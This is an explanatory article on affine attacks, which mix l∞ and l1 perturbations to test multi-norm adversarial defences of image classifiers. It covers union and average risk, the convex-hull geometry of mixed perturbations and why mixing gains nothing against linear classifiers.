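# Affine attacks: mixing perturbation types to test multi-norm adversarial defences

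## What does it mean to resist several kinds of perturbation at once?

An affine attack tests an image classifier by splitting one attack budget between two kinds of change to an image, such as a faint change to every pixel and a heavy change to a few. Tramèr and Boneh introduced it in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) to test models that already had some resistance to each kind of change on its own.

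A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed set of labels. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, x is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (red, green and blue values for each of 32 by 32 pixels), and the label is one of ten, such as "ship" or "frog". A neural network learns f from labelled examples by adjusting its parameters θ to make a loss L(θ, x, y) small on average, where y is the correct label and the loss is large when the network does badly on x.

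Networks that do well on ordinary photographs can fail on altered copies that look the same to a person. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines an adversarial example as a point x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, where the perturbation δ has size at most ε, the attacker's budget. The threat model is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Zhao concedes that a limit on size does not fully explain what looks similar to a person, but defends this choice because it makes the attacker's power explicit and reproducible.

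### Three ways to measure a change

"Size" needs a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. Three norms dominate this literature. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the l∞ norm is the largest single change. For the perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) they come out as follows:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = 0.4$$

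The differences between the l∞, l2 and l1 norms look slight on a vector of three numbers but are enormous on the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) uses the now-standard CIFAR-10 budgets of ε∞ = 8/255, ε2 = 0.5 and ε1 = 12, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Under the l∞ budget, an attacker may shift every colour value by 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, which a viewer would hardly notice. Under the l1 budget, the attacker can change twelve colour values from 0 to 1, enough to turn four black pixels white, but must then leave the rest of the image alone. The l2 budget sits between the two and allows a change of 0.5 in a single value, or of about two steps out of 255 in all of them.

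None of these threat models contains another. An l∞ attacker who changes every value by the full allowance produces a perturbation with an l1 norm of about 96, eight times the l1 budget. An l1 attacker who whitens four pixels changes individual values by about 32 times the l∞ budget. So a guarantee of robustness to one set of perturbations is, by itself, little evidence of robustness to the others.

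### Training against an attacker

The main defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form, as a minimum over parameters of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

Here S is the threat model and the expectation is over the data. The inner maximisation is an attack that finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images instead of the clean ones. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation in S causes a high loss on that image.

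Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point inside the threat model. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, meaning how fast the loss would rise if each colour value went up a little, and takes a step that raises the loss. If the step has left the threat model, the attack projects back to the nearest allowed point, and then it repeats. For the l∞ norm one step is

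$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π the projection. The sign appears because under an l∞ limit the best small move changes every value by the same amount, up or down. Under l2 the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to unit length. Under l1 the best small move changes only the one value with the largest gradient, which makes for a very slow attack, and Tramèr and Boneh therefore wrote a version that moves a chosen fraction of the values at each step.

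Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD approximates the worst-case perturbation by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients. But a failed attack doesn't by itself prove that a model is robust. The cause may be gradient masking, where the model's gradients mislead the attack and make the model look more robust than it is. Tramèr and Boneh found an instance on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their l∞-trained network had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. This left PGD under the l1 and l2 norms without a useful gradient to follow, so it mostly failed, while attacks that use no gradients succeeded.

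### Robustness to one norm often fails to transfer

The formula above uses a single perturbation set S, and adversarial training makes a network robust to perturbations in that set. Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 three times on CIFAR-10, once against each norm, then attacked each copy under all three norms with strong automated versions of PGD. The entries are the percentages of test images the network still classified correctly.

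| Trained against | No attack | l∞ attack | l2 attack | l1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 |
| l2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 |
| l1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 |

The l∞-trained network keeps 48.1% accuracy under the l∞ attack it was trained against, but only 6.3% under the l1 attack. The l1-trained copy keeps 59.5% at the same l1 budget, so the size of the budget alone doesn't explain the drop. All three networks remain robust under the l2 attack.

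Better l∞ training has not closed the gap between l∞ and l1 robustness. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested twenty CIFAR-10 defences with large ensembles of attacks at the same budgets. One of the two strongest l∞ models in their pool keeps 67.8% accuracy under l∞ attacks but only 10.4% under l1. Those figures are roughly twenty and four points higher, respectively, than the ResNet-18's. Robustness transfers better in the other direction. An l1-trained model in the pool keeps 51.7% under l1 and 35.7% under l∞. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of full-size photographs, Croce and Hein report an l∞-trained network that falls from 29.8% under l∞ to zero under l1.

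These comparisons depend on the budgets chosen, and a poor choice can make one attack look stronger than it is. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested a wide range of budgets, using 32 attacks of five types on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Training against strong elastic attacks, which warp the image smoothly, generally raised accuracy against those attacks and lowered it against every other type. This pattern held across the range, so it cannot be the result of one badly chosen budget. Robustness to one type can fail to transfer to another, and can also reduce robustness to it.

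A first-order calculation partly explains this. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each change times the matching entry of the gradient. The best l∞ attacker changes every value a little and gains ε∞ times the *sum* of the absolute gradient entries. The best l1 attacker spends the whole budget where the gradient is steepest and gains ε1 times the *largest* absolute entry. A network's loss can therefore rise sharply under one attack and only slightly under the other. If twelve colour values have gradient 0.1 and all others have zero, then with the CIFAR-10 budgets the l∞ attacker gains about 0.04 and the l1 attacker 1.2. If all 3,072 values have gradient 0.01 instead, the gains are about 0.96 for l∞ and 0.12 for l1.

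Tramèr and Boneh prove that this conflict is unavoidable in an artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature, x₀, equals y with high probability, and d further features are each weakly correlated with y. These weak features are Gaussian with variance 1 and mean yη, where η shrinks like 1/√d. A classifier that uses only x₀ resists any l∞ perturbation smaller than 1, but an l1 attacker with a budget of 1 can overturn it. A classifier that sums the weak features is harder to attack in l1, because their combined signal grows like √d, but an l∞ attacker can reverse that signal by shifting each feature by only 2η. Their theorem sets ε∞ = 2η and ε1 = 2 and shows that every classifier has an error rate of at least one half when averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always answering "+1".

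The conflict is less severe in real images than in this example, as Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge. The l1-trained network still gets 22.1% right under l∞ attack, which is evidence that the two kinds of robustness overlap to some extent. But the example explains why more l∞ training need not help against l1 attacks, since the features that survive one attack may be the ones that the other destroys.

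### Union and average risk

If robustness does not transfer, a defender who cares about several norms has to ask for all of them, and there is more than one way to keep score. Write S₁, …, Sₙ for the threat models. For a single one, the adversarial risk is the share of inputs on which some allowed perturbation causes an error:

$$R(f; S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) \neq y\} \Big]$$

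Tramèr and Boneh extend it to several threat models in two ways:

$$R_{\max} = R(f; S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n), \qquad R_{\mathrm{avg}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} R(f; S_i)$$

The average risk is the mean of a model's error rates against each perturbation type separately. The union risk, R_max, assumes an attacker who can pick, for each input, whichever perturbation type works and use that type's full budget. Union accuracy is 1 − R_max. Tramèr and Boneh call the union the more natural measure for security, since a real attacker needs only one perturbation type to succeed.

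Union accuracy can be lower than accuracy under any single norm. Take four images and two attacks:

| Image | l∞ attack | l1 attack | Attacker's choice of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | correct | wrong |
| B | correct | wrong | wrong |
| C | correct | correct | correct |
| D | correct | correct | correct |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 50% |

Each attack alone defeats one image in four, so the average accuracy is 75%. The union attacker uses l∞ on A and l1 on B and defeats both, which lowers union accuracy to 50%. If both attacks had succeeded on the same image instead, union accuracy would have been 75%. *S2O* (2026) notes that union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy. How far it falls below that figure depends on how much the sets of images defeated by each attack overlap.

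Both cases occur among Croce and Hein's three networks. The l1-trained network has a union accuracy of 22.1%, the same as its l∞ accuracy, so at this precision the images that withstand the l∞ attack also withstand the other two. The l2-trained network scores 27.3% under the l∞ attack, 68.7% under l2 and 25.3% under l1, but 20.9% under the union. About 4.4% of images therefore withstand l1, the most damaging single attack, but fall to at least one of the others.

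A "union" column in a published table can report something other than union accuracy. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for the plain average of l∞ and l2 accuracy. For a standard l∞-trained ResNet-18, it lists 44.37% for l∞, 56.99% for l2 and 50.68% for "union", but true union accuracy could not exceed the lower of the first two figures, 44.37%.

Each risk suggests a way to train. In the "max" strategy the trainer runs every attack on each image and updates the network on the single worst result:

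$$\min_\theta \sum_{j} \; \max_{i} \; \max_{\delta \in S_i} L(\theta, x_j + \delta, y_j)$$

In the "avg" strategy the trainer keeps all the results and averages their losses:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{j} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta \in S_i} L(\theta, x_j + \delta, y_j)$$

With either strategy, training time grows with the number of norms. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for all three norms, a pass through the data took 466 seconds with "max" and 479 with "avg", against 151 for l∞ training alone. Trained from scratch, their "max" network reaches a union accuracy of 44.0% and their "avg" network 40.1%, well above the 22.1% of the best single-norm network. The "avg" network is slightly ahead on the mean of the three norms, 53.8% to 53.4%, so each strategy does better on the measure it optimises. The "avg" network is also more accurate on clean images and under l1 and l2,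 but it is weaker under l∞, which accounts for most of the union attacker's successes.

Neither network is as accurate under a given norm as a network trained for that norm alone. The "max" network is about two points less accurate under l∞ and eleven points less accurate under l1 than the networks trained for only those norms. Tramèr and Boneh saw similar losses in their own experiments, usually 5 to 10 percentage points of extra error. Later methods need less computation to train for several norms, and the papers on them also mostly report union accuracy as the main result.

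That number rests on the assumption that an attacker, who may choose a different perturbation type for each image, uses only one type at a time. A real attacker could combine them. Suppose the attacker raises every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255, half the l∞ budget, and then raises twelve of them by a further 0.5, half the l1 budget. The resulting perturbation has an l∞ norm of about 0.52, an l2 norm of about 2 and an l1 norm of about 54. It lies outside all three threat models, so a test of union accuracy doesn't include it, even though each of its two parts uses only half the budget the model was trained to withstand. Union accuracy therefore leaves open whether a model that resists every full-strength attack of a single type also resists an attacker who mixes types on one image.

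## What is an affine attack, and which perturbations does it allow?

An affine attack, as Tramèr and Boneh define it, takes a perturbation r₁ from one set and r₂ from another, scales each down by its share of the budget, and adds them:

$$r = \beta\, r_1 + (1-\beta)\, r_2, \qquad r_1 \in S_1,\; r_2 \in S_2,\; 0 \le \beta \le 1$$

The mixing weight β is the share of the budget that goes to the first perturbation type. If S₁ is a norm ball (all perturbations up to size ε in some norm), scaling it by β gives the ball of radius βε. With the standard CIFAR-10 budgets of ε∞ = 8/255 and ε1 = 12, an attacker who puts 30% of the budget into l∞ noise can shift every colour value by up to 2.4/255 and has an l1 budget of 8.4 left.

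The attacker picks β separately for each image. Setting β to 1 or 0 gives an attack of one type at full strength, so an affine attacker can do everything a union attacker can. If both attackers always find the worst perturbation available to them, affine accuracy can't be higher than union accuracy.

The name is slightly misleading. In geometry, an affine combination is a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1, and some of them may be negative. The attack allows only weights between 0 and 1, so its results are *convex* combinations, or ordinary weighted averages. Without that restriction, the budget would not limit the attacker, who could set β = 11 to use eleven times the first budget and ten times the second. Raising β further would put any perturbation within reach.

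### The affine set is a convex hull

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Every l1, l2 and l∞ ball is convex. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, which consists of all weighted averages of the set's points. For two convex sets, an affine attack can reach exactly the perturbations in the convex hull of their union.

One half of the proof is immediate. An affine perturbation is a weighted average of a point in S₁ and a point in S₂, so it lies in the hull. For the other half, take any point of the hull. It may be an average of many points, some from S₁ (call them aᵢ, with weights λᵢ) and some from S₂ (bⱼ, with weights μⱼ), where all the weights together add up to 1. Let β be the total weight on the points from S₁. If β is 0 or 1, the point is an average of points from one convex set and so already belongs to that set.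 Otherwise, group the terms:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i a_i + \sum_j \mu_j b_j = \beta \underbrace{\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\beta}\, a_i}_{r_1} + (1-\beta) \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{\mu_j}{1-\beta}\, b_j}_{r_2}$$

The weights λᵢ/β add up to 1, so r₁ is a weighted average of points in S₁ and belongs to S₁ because S₁ is convex. Likewise, r₂ belongs to S₂. The point therefore has the form βr₁ + (1−β)r₂, so an affine attack can reach it.

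This is easy to draw for an image with only two colour values. Let ε∞ = 2 and ε1 = 3, on an arbitrary scale. The l∞ ball is a square with corners at (±2, ±2), and the l1 ball is a diamond with corners at (±3, 0) and (0, ±3). The corners of each stick out of the other, so their union is an eight-pointed star. Joining neighbouring tips of the star with straight lines gives the convex hull, an octagon with one edge running from (3, 0) to (2, 2).

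| Point | Largest change (l∞ limit: 2) | Total change (l1 limit: 3) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 4 | corner of the square |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | corner of the diamond |
| (2.5, 0.75) | 2.5 | 3.25 | outside both balls, inside the octagon |
| (2.5, 1) | 2.5 | 3.5 | outside both balls, on the octagon's edge |
| (2.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 4 | outside the octagon |

The point (2.5, 1) is the midpoint of (3, 0) and (2, 2). An affine attacker can reach it with β = ½, by adding a half-strength l1 perturbation (1.5, 0) to a half-strength l∞ perturbation (1, 1). A union attacker can't reach it. In two dimensions, mixing adds only four thin pairs of triangles to the star, increasing the area from 20 to the octagon's 24.

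### Testing whether a perturbation is in the set

With 3,072 colour values there is nothing to draw, but a simple test decides whether a given perturbation r lies in the affine set for l∞ and l1. Take l∞ as the first type. The attacker has to split r into a part a, which counts against the l∞ budget, and a part b, which counts against the l1 budget. Dividing each part's norm by its budget gives the share it uses up. So r is in the affine set exactly when the cheapest split uses no more than one whole budget:

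$$\min_{a+b=r} \left( \frac{\|a\|_\infty}{\varepsilon_\infty} + \frac{\|b\|_1}{\varepsilon_1} \right) \le 1$$

Suppose the attacker limits every entry of a to some level t. It costs nothing more to use that allowance in full, since the l∞ norm depends only on the largest entry. Any entry of r below t in absolute value therefore goes entirely into a. Larger entries are clipped at t, and the excess goes into b. That leaves only t to choose:

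$$\min_{t \ge 0} \left( \frac{t}{\varepsilon_\infty} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon_1} \sum_i \max(|r_i| - t,\, 0) \right) \le 1$$

For example, let ε∞ = 2, ε1 = 4 and r = (3, 1, 1, 1), and add the norms of the l∞ and l1 parts, each divided by its ε. At t = 0, the l1 part is all of r and the total is 6/4 = 1.5. At t = 1, the l∞ part contributes ½ and the remaining change of 2 in the first entry contributes another ½, for a total of 1. The total rises to 1.25 at t = 2 and to 1.5 at t = 3, where the l∞ part is all of r. The smallest total is exactly 1, so r lies on the boundary of the affine set, although it is outside both the l∞ and l1 balls.

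To solve for t in general, multiply the cost by ε1 and write k = ε1/ε∞. The quantity to minimise is now kt + Σ max(|rᵢ| − t, 0). Raising t slightly adds k times the increase to the first term and takes the same increase off the second term once for every entry still above t. So it pays to raise t as long as more than k entries exceed it. If k is a whole number smaller than the number of colour values, the attacker can stop at the (k+1)th largest entry. The sum then has at most k non-zero terms, and kt cancels against the t subtracted from each of the k largest entries. Writing |r|₍₁₎ for the largest absolute entry, |r|₍₂₎ for the next and so on, the condition becomes

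$$|r|_{(1)} + |r|_{(2)} + \dots + |r|_{(k)} \le \varepsilon_1$$

A perturbation is in the affine set exactly when its k largest absolute entries add up to at most ε1. If k isn't a whole number and m is its whole part, the m largest entries count in full and the next one counts with weight k − m. In the two-dimensional example k is 1.5, so the larger absolute entry plus half the smaller one must be at most ε1. For (2.5, 1) that sum is 2.5 + 0.5 = 3, which is exactly ε1.

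Since ε1 = kε∞, the test is equivalent to requiring that the average of the k largest changes be at most ε∞. The l∞ ball limits the single largest change to ε∞, while the l1 ball limits the total of all changes to kε∞.

We can also prove directly that the condition is necessary. For any k entries and any choice of signs, the sum of the signed entries is at most kε∞ = ε1 for an l∞ perturbation, and at most ε1 for an l1 perturbation. A mixture's sum is a weighted average of these two sums, so it is also at most ε1. Therefore, no mixture produces r if the sizes of the k largest changes in r add up to more than ε1.

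Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, derive the same boundary geometrically while finding the largest l2 ball inside the hull. They show that, for each flat face of the hull, m entries have weight 1/ε1, one more has weight 1/ε∞ − m/ε1, and the rest have weight zero. Multiplying these weights by ε1 gives the weights in the test, including the fractional one.

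Researchers in other fields also treat the sum of the k largest entries as a norm. Pavlikov and Uryasev defined it in *CVaR norm and applications in optimization* (2014), both as a sum of largest entries and as a minimum over a threshold. Gong, Hu and Zou (2025), in *Norms Based on Generalized Expected-Shortfalls and Applications*, restate the two formulas and connect them to expected shortfall, which banks use to measure the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. The formula that minimises over ways to split the vector appears in *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022), a paper on how much load a structure can bear.

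There is also a proof by duality. In any direction w, the furthest an l∞ perturbation can go is ε∞‖w‖₁, and the furthest an l1 perturbation can go is ε1‖w‖∞. Averaging can't extend either, so the hull's reach is the larger of the two:

$$\max(\varepsilon_\infty \|w\|_1,\; \varepsilon_1 \|w\|_\infty) = \varepsilon_1 \max\!\left(\frac{\|w\|_1}{k},\; \|w\|_\infty\right)$$

The last factor is the dual of the largest-k norm, which is the furthest a perturbation of size 1 in that norm can reach in direction w. *Optimistic Robust Optimization With Applications To Machine Learning* (Norton, Takeda and Mafusalov, 2017) gives this dual for fractional as well as whole k, and *The Largest-K-Norm for General Measure Spaces and a DC Reformulation* (2024) extends it from lists of numbers to functions. Because a closed convex set is determined by how far it reaches in each direction, the affine set is the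 ball of radius ε1 in the largest-k norm.

### What the test allows on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh use budgets of ε∞ = 4/255 and ε1 = 2000/255, so k is 500, about a sixth of the 3,072 colour values. In steps of 1/255, the l∞ budget is 4 per value and the l1 budget is 2,000 in total. An affine perturbation can change its 500 most heavily changed values by at most 2,000 steps in total. The other 2,572 values don't count towards that limit, but by definition none of them changes by more than any of the 500.

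Suppose an attacker sets β = ½, raises every value by 2 steps, and raises twenty of them by a further 50. The 500 largest changes then total 20 × 52 + 480 × 2 = 2,000 steps, so the perturbation just passes. Yet its largest change is thirteen times the l∞ budget, and its total change of 7,144 steps is about 3.6 times the l1 budget. A union attacker would have to shrink it to 28% of its size before it fit within either budget. The gap between the hull and the union is slight in two dimensions but can be large in thousands.

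How the attacker spreads the l1 part also matters. If the attacker spreads the same 1,000 steps over 1,000 values, one step each, the 500 largest changes are 3 steps each and add up to only 1,500, which wastes a quarter of the budget. An l1 part that uses its full share wastes nothing if it changes at most 500 values, each in the same direction as the l∞ noise.

With the standard budgets of 8/255 and 12, k is 382.5. For the perturbation that raises every value by 4/255 and twelve of them by a further 0.5, the 382 largest changes plus half of the next add up to 12 × 0.5 + 382.5 × 4/255 = 6 + 6 = 12, so the perturbation is exactly on the boundary of the affine set.

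### Shared budgets and full budgets

An affine attack chooses β for each image and shares one budget between the two perturbation types, but other attacks can mix the types differently. Fixing β, say at ½ for every image, limits the attacker to one slice of the affine set. In a full-budget combination, the attacker uses both budgets in full, adding any r₁ from S₁ to any r₂ from S₂ without scaling either, and can reach a much larger set of perturbations than the affine set.

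The clipping argument gives a test for each. With β fixed, the attacker clips r at βε∞, and the excess must add up to no more than (1−β)ε1. With full budgets, the attacker clips at ε∞ and the excess may add up to ε1. In the two-dimensional example the sets compare as follows:

| Attacker's options | Reaches (3, 0) and (2, 2)? | Reaches (2.5, 1)? | Reaches (5, 2)? | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either type alone, at full strength (union) | yes | no | no | 20 |
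| Both types, β fixed at ½ | no | yes | no | 20.5 |
| Both types, β free (affine set) | yes | yes | no | 24 |
| Both types, each at full strength | yes | yes | yes | 82 |

An attacker with β fixed at ½ can reach the mixed point (2.5, 1) but not (3, 0) or (2, 2), where one perturbation type is used at full strength. A model could resist every equal mixture and still be fooled by a plain l1 attack. Testing at one fixed β therefore can't replace a test of the union, and it covers only part of the affine set.

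Full-budget combinations make the attacker stronger for reasons that have little to do with mixing. The sum r₁ + r₂ is twice the average ½r₁ + ½r₂, so the full-budget set is the half-and-half slice at double size, with four times the area (82 against 20.5). For example, the average of two l∞ perturbations within 8/255 is also within 8/255, so an affine attack gains nothing from mixing l∞ with itself. Adding the two at full strength allows changes of up to 16/255, which is an l∞ attack with double the budget.

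A model that fails against full-budget combinations may be failing because the perturbation is bigger. If it fails against affine attacks but not against the union, the mixture itself is responsible, because the budget was no larger. A full-budget test may suit a defender who expects attackers to face two separate limits, but its results aren't comparable with affine accuracy.

### Valid pixel values

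Colour values in a perturbed image must stay between 0 and 1, so attackers usually clip the image back into that range. Clipping only makes changes smaller, and the largest-entries test depends only on their absolute sizes, so a clipped perturbation stays in the affine set. However, any budget used on the part removed by clipping is wasted. Tramèr and Boneh's l1 attack avoids some of this waste by ignoring a value that is already at 0 or 1 when the gradient would push it out of range.

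Which perturbations the attacker can reach depends on whether the limit applies before or after mixing. In the octagon example, suppose the first value can rise by at most 2.5 before it hits the top of its range. The attacker can still reach (2.5, 1) by adding half of (3, 0) to half of (2, 2), because the final image is valid even though (3, 0) on its own is not. If both full-strength perturbations had to be valid before mixing, the diamond would be cut off where the first value rises by 2.5. The second value could rise by at most 0.5 there, so no mixture would reach (2.5, 1).

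When β = ½ and a colour value is 0 (black), the l1 part's effect depends on where the pixel limit applies. If the full-strength l1 perturbation must be valid, it can raise the value by at most 1, so the half-strength version adds at most 0.5. If only the final image must be valid, the l1 part can raise the value almost to 1. Tramèr and Boneh define the attack by scaling the two perturbation sets and then adding them. With ordinary norm balls as those sets and the pixel limit on the final image, this definition allows the larger set of perturbations, as in the second case.

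### Sets that are not convex

The hull proof assumes that the average of two allowed perturbations of the same type is also allowed. This assumption fails for few-pixel attacks, which limit the number of changed pixels (the l0 "norm") but not the size of each change. If the limit is eight pixels, two perturbations that each change eight pixels with no overlap are allowed, but their average changes sixteen.

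In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) work out which perturbations averaging adds. For each pixel, they measure how far each colour channel has moved as a fraction of the distance to the limit it is moving towards, and take the largest fraction. A valid image lies in the hull of the attacks on at most t pixels exactly when these fractions add up to at most t. For example, with three grey pixels and t = 2, averaging the three ways of turning two pixels white moves all three pixels two-thirds of the way to white. On a 32 by 32 image with t = 8, the hull includes faint noise that moves all 1,024 pixels 1/128 of the way to black or white, which an attacker limited to eight pixels could not produce.

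When an affine attack mixes a few-pixel perturbation with l∞ noise, its sparse part still changes at most t pixels, so the affine set is smaller than the hull of the union and the largest-entries test doesn't apply. The formula also shows how close l1 and few-pixel attacks are. If each colour value counts separately, the valid l1 perturbations of an all-black image with ε1 = 12 are exactly the averages of changes to at most 12 values.

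It is also less clear what sharing a budget means when the set of perturbations isn't convex. Halving every perturbation in a norm ball gives the same set as halving the budget. But if an attack can change eight pixels, halving its perturbations still lets it change eight, at half strength, whereas halving its budget lets it change four at full strength.

Rotations and shifts raise the same problem. The average of two rotated copies of an image is a double exposure, which no single rotation can produce. Adding half the pixel difference between an image and its rotated copy gives a faded overlay of the two. Tramèr and Boneh instead scale the angles and distances, which can take the attacker outside the hull. For example, if an image has a dot of brightness 0.9 on a background of 0.1 and shifts of up to three pixels are allowed, a one-pixel shift uses a third of that budget but darkens the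 dot's old position by the full 0.8. The attacker can then darken that position a little more with l∞ noise at two-thirds strength. If ε∞ is below 0.8, no weighted average of permitted shifts and permitted noise darkens it by more than 0.8.

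## If a model resists each kind of noise alone, must it resist their mixtures?

A linear classifier that resists l∞ noise and l1 noise separately also resists their mixtures, provided that limits on valid pixel values do not interfere. Tramèr and Boneh prove this in their Claim 3, and they construct a task where it does not hold for non-linear classifiers. On that task, one classifier gets about 65% of inputs right against the union, where the attacker picks one type of noise for each input, but no classifier can do better than guessing against mixtures.

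### Why mixing gains nothing against a linear classifier

A linear classifier for two labels multiplies each colour value by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and outputs the sign of the total: f(x) = sign(w·x + b), where w is the list of weights. For an image with label y, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. The attacker has to change the score enough to reduce that margin to zero.

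A perturbation r changes the score by w·r, whatever the image. For an affine perturbation this is

$$w \cdot r = \beta\,(w \cdot r_1) + (1-\beta)\,(w \cdot r_2)$$

which is a weighted average of the changes that r₁ and r₂ would each cause at full strength. An average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers. So either r₁ alone or r₂ alone does at least as much damage as the mixture, and a union attacker can use either.

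The most that an affine attacker can move the score is therefore the reach of the convex hull in the direction w, as in the duality argument above:

$$\max_{r \in S_{\text{affine}}} w \cdot r = \max(\varepsilon_\infty \|w\|_1,\; \varepsilon_1 \|w\|_\infty)$$

An image withstands the affine attack if its margin is larger than this, and the same condition applies to the union, so affine accuracy equals union accuracy on any dataset. Zhao notes that the distance from a point to a linear boundary is its margin divided by the norm of the weights, using the dual of the norm that measures the distance. An image is therefore safe from both attackers if it lies more than ε∞ from the boundary in l∞ distance and more than ε1 from it in l1 distance.

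For the two-value example with ε∞ = 2 and ε1 = 3, the table lists how far three perturbations move the score under three choices of weights.

| Weights | l∞ alone: (2, 2) | l1 alone: (3, 0) | Half of each: (2.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| (2, 1) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (3, 1) | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |

The mixture's effect is always halfway between the effects of the other two perturbations. At best it equals them, when the weights are (2, 1) and the decision boundary is parallel to the octagon's edge from (2, 2) to (3, 0).

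The proof applies only when both perturbations are lists of numbers that the attacker adds to the image. Rotations don't work this way, and Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing l∞ noise with small rotations and shifts can beat even a linear classifier.

### Earlier work on linear classifiers

The formula for the attacker's best move predates affine attacks. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) studied linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0), which is zero for examples with a margin of at least 1 and rises linearly as the margin shrinks below 1. They proved that if no linear boundary perfectly separates the training examples, training against an attacker is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on the weights. The penalty is the largest value of w·δ over the perturbations δ available to the attacker.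 It is proportional to ‖w‖∞ for an l1 attacker and to ‖w‖₁ for an l∞ attacker.

Their attacker has a single budget for the whole training set, unlike the attacker in adversarial training. It may spend the whole budget on one example or give each example a share αᵢ, with the shares adding up to 1. The proof uses the same averaging argument as Claim 3. If no boundary separates the data, the classifier gets at least one training example wrong, and the hinge loss on that example rises by the full w·δ. Spreading the budget over several examples raises the total loss by at most a weighted average of the increases possible from attacking a single example.

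Xu and colleagues require the set of perturbations to contain zero, be bounded and be symmetric, but not to be convex. The union of an l1 ball and an l∞ ball therefore qualifies, and so does its convex hull. The penalty is max(ε∞‖w‖₁, ε1‖w‖∞) in both cases, so in their setting, training a linear classifier against the union also trains it against every mixture. They don't discuss mixtures, but this follows directly from their theorem.

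Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, applied the theorem to spam filters, detectors of malicious PDF files and handwritten digits. A spammer trying to change as few words as possible is roughly an l1 attacker, and the matching penalty, ‖w‖∞, spreads the weights evenly so that the outcome doesn't depend on any single word. In their experiments, the classifier with this penalty resisted such sparse attacks best. On the digits, the standard classifier with an l2 penalty was more secure against dense l2 attacks. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by exactly analysing linear models with many features. It found that the best penalty is often the dual norm of the perturbation, and that the choice matters more as the allowed perturbation grows.

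One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Tramèr and Boneh wrote that Demontis and colleagues had already investigated the definition of affine attacks for linear classifiers. This is only partly right. Demontis and colleagues ran their l1 and l2 attacks separately and never combined two perturbations in one attack. What they did combine was two penalties:

$$(1-\rho)\,\|w\|_1 + \rho\,\|w\|_\infty, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

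They called this the octagonal regulariser and introduced it because the ‖w‖∞ penalty, though it gives secure classifiers, leaves almost every weight non-zero, which makes the classifiers slow on small devices. Adding some ‖w‖₁ sets many weights to zero with a modest loss of security.

By the theorem of Xu and colleagues, however, the octagonal regulariser is also the right penalty against an attacker who always combines l∞ noise, using a share 1−ρ of the budget, with l1 noise, using the remaining share ρ. This is a mixture with β fixed in advance. The 2016 conference paper therefore contained the mathematics of a mixed attack, but used it to get sparse weights. Against an affine attacker, the corresponding penalty is the larger of the two terms instead of their weighted average.

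### Convex regions of correct classification

The linear result is a special case of a more general one about convex sets. For an image x with label y, consider the set of perturbations r for which the classifier still outputs y. If this set is convex and contains both norm balls, it also contains every weighted average of their points. It therefore contains the whole affine set, so no mixture can succeed.

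A linear classifier with two labels satisfies the condition because its region for each label is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, and half-spaces are convex. Croce and Hein use this argument in their 2019 paper on provable robustness. With ten labels, the region where "ship" beats the other nine is an intersection of nine half-spaces, which is also convex. Claim 3 therefore holds for linear classifiers with any number of labels.

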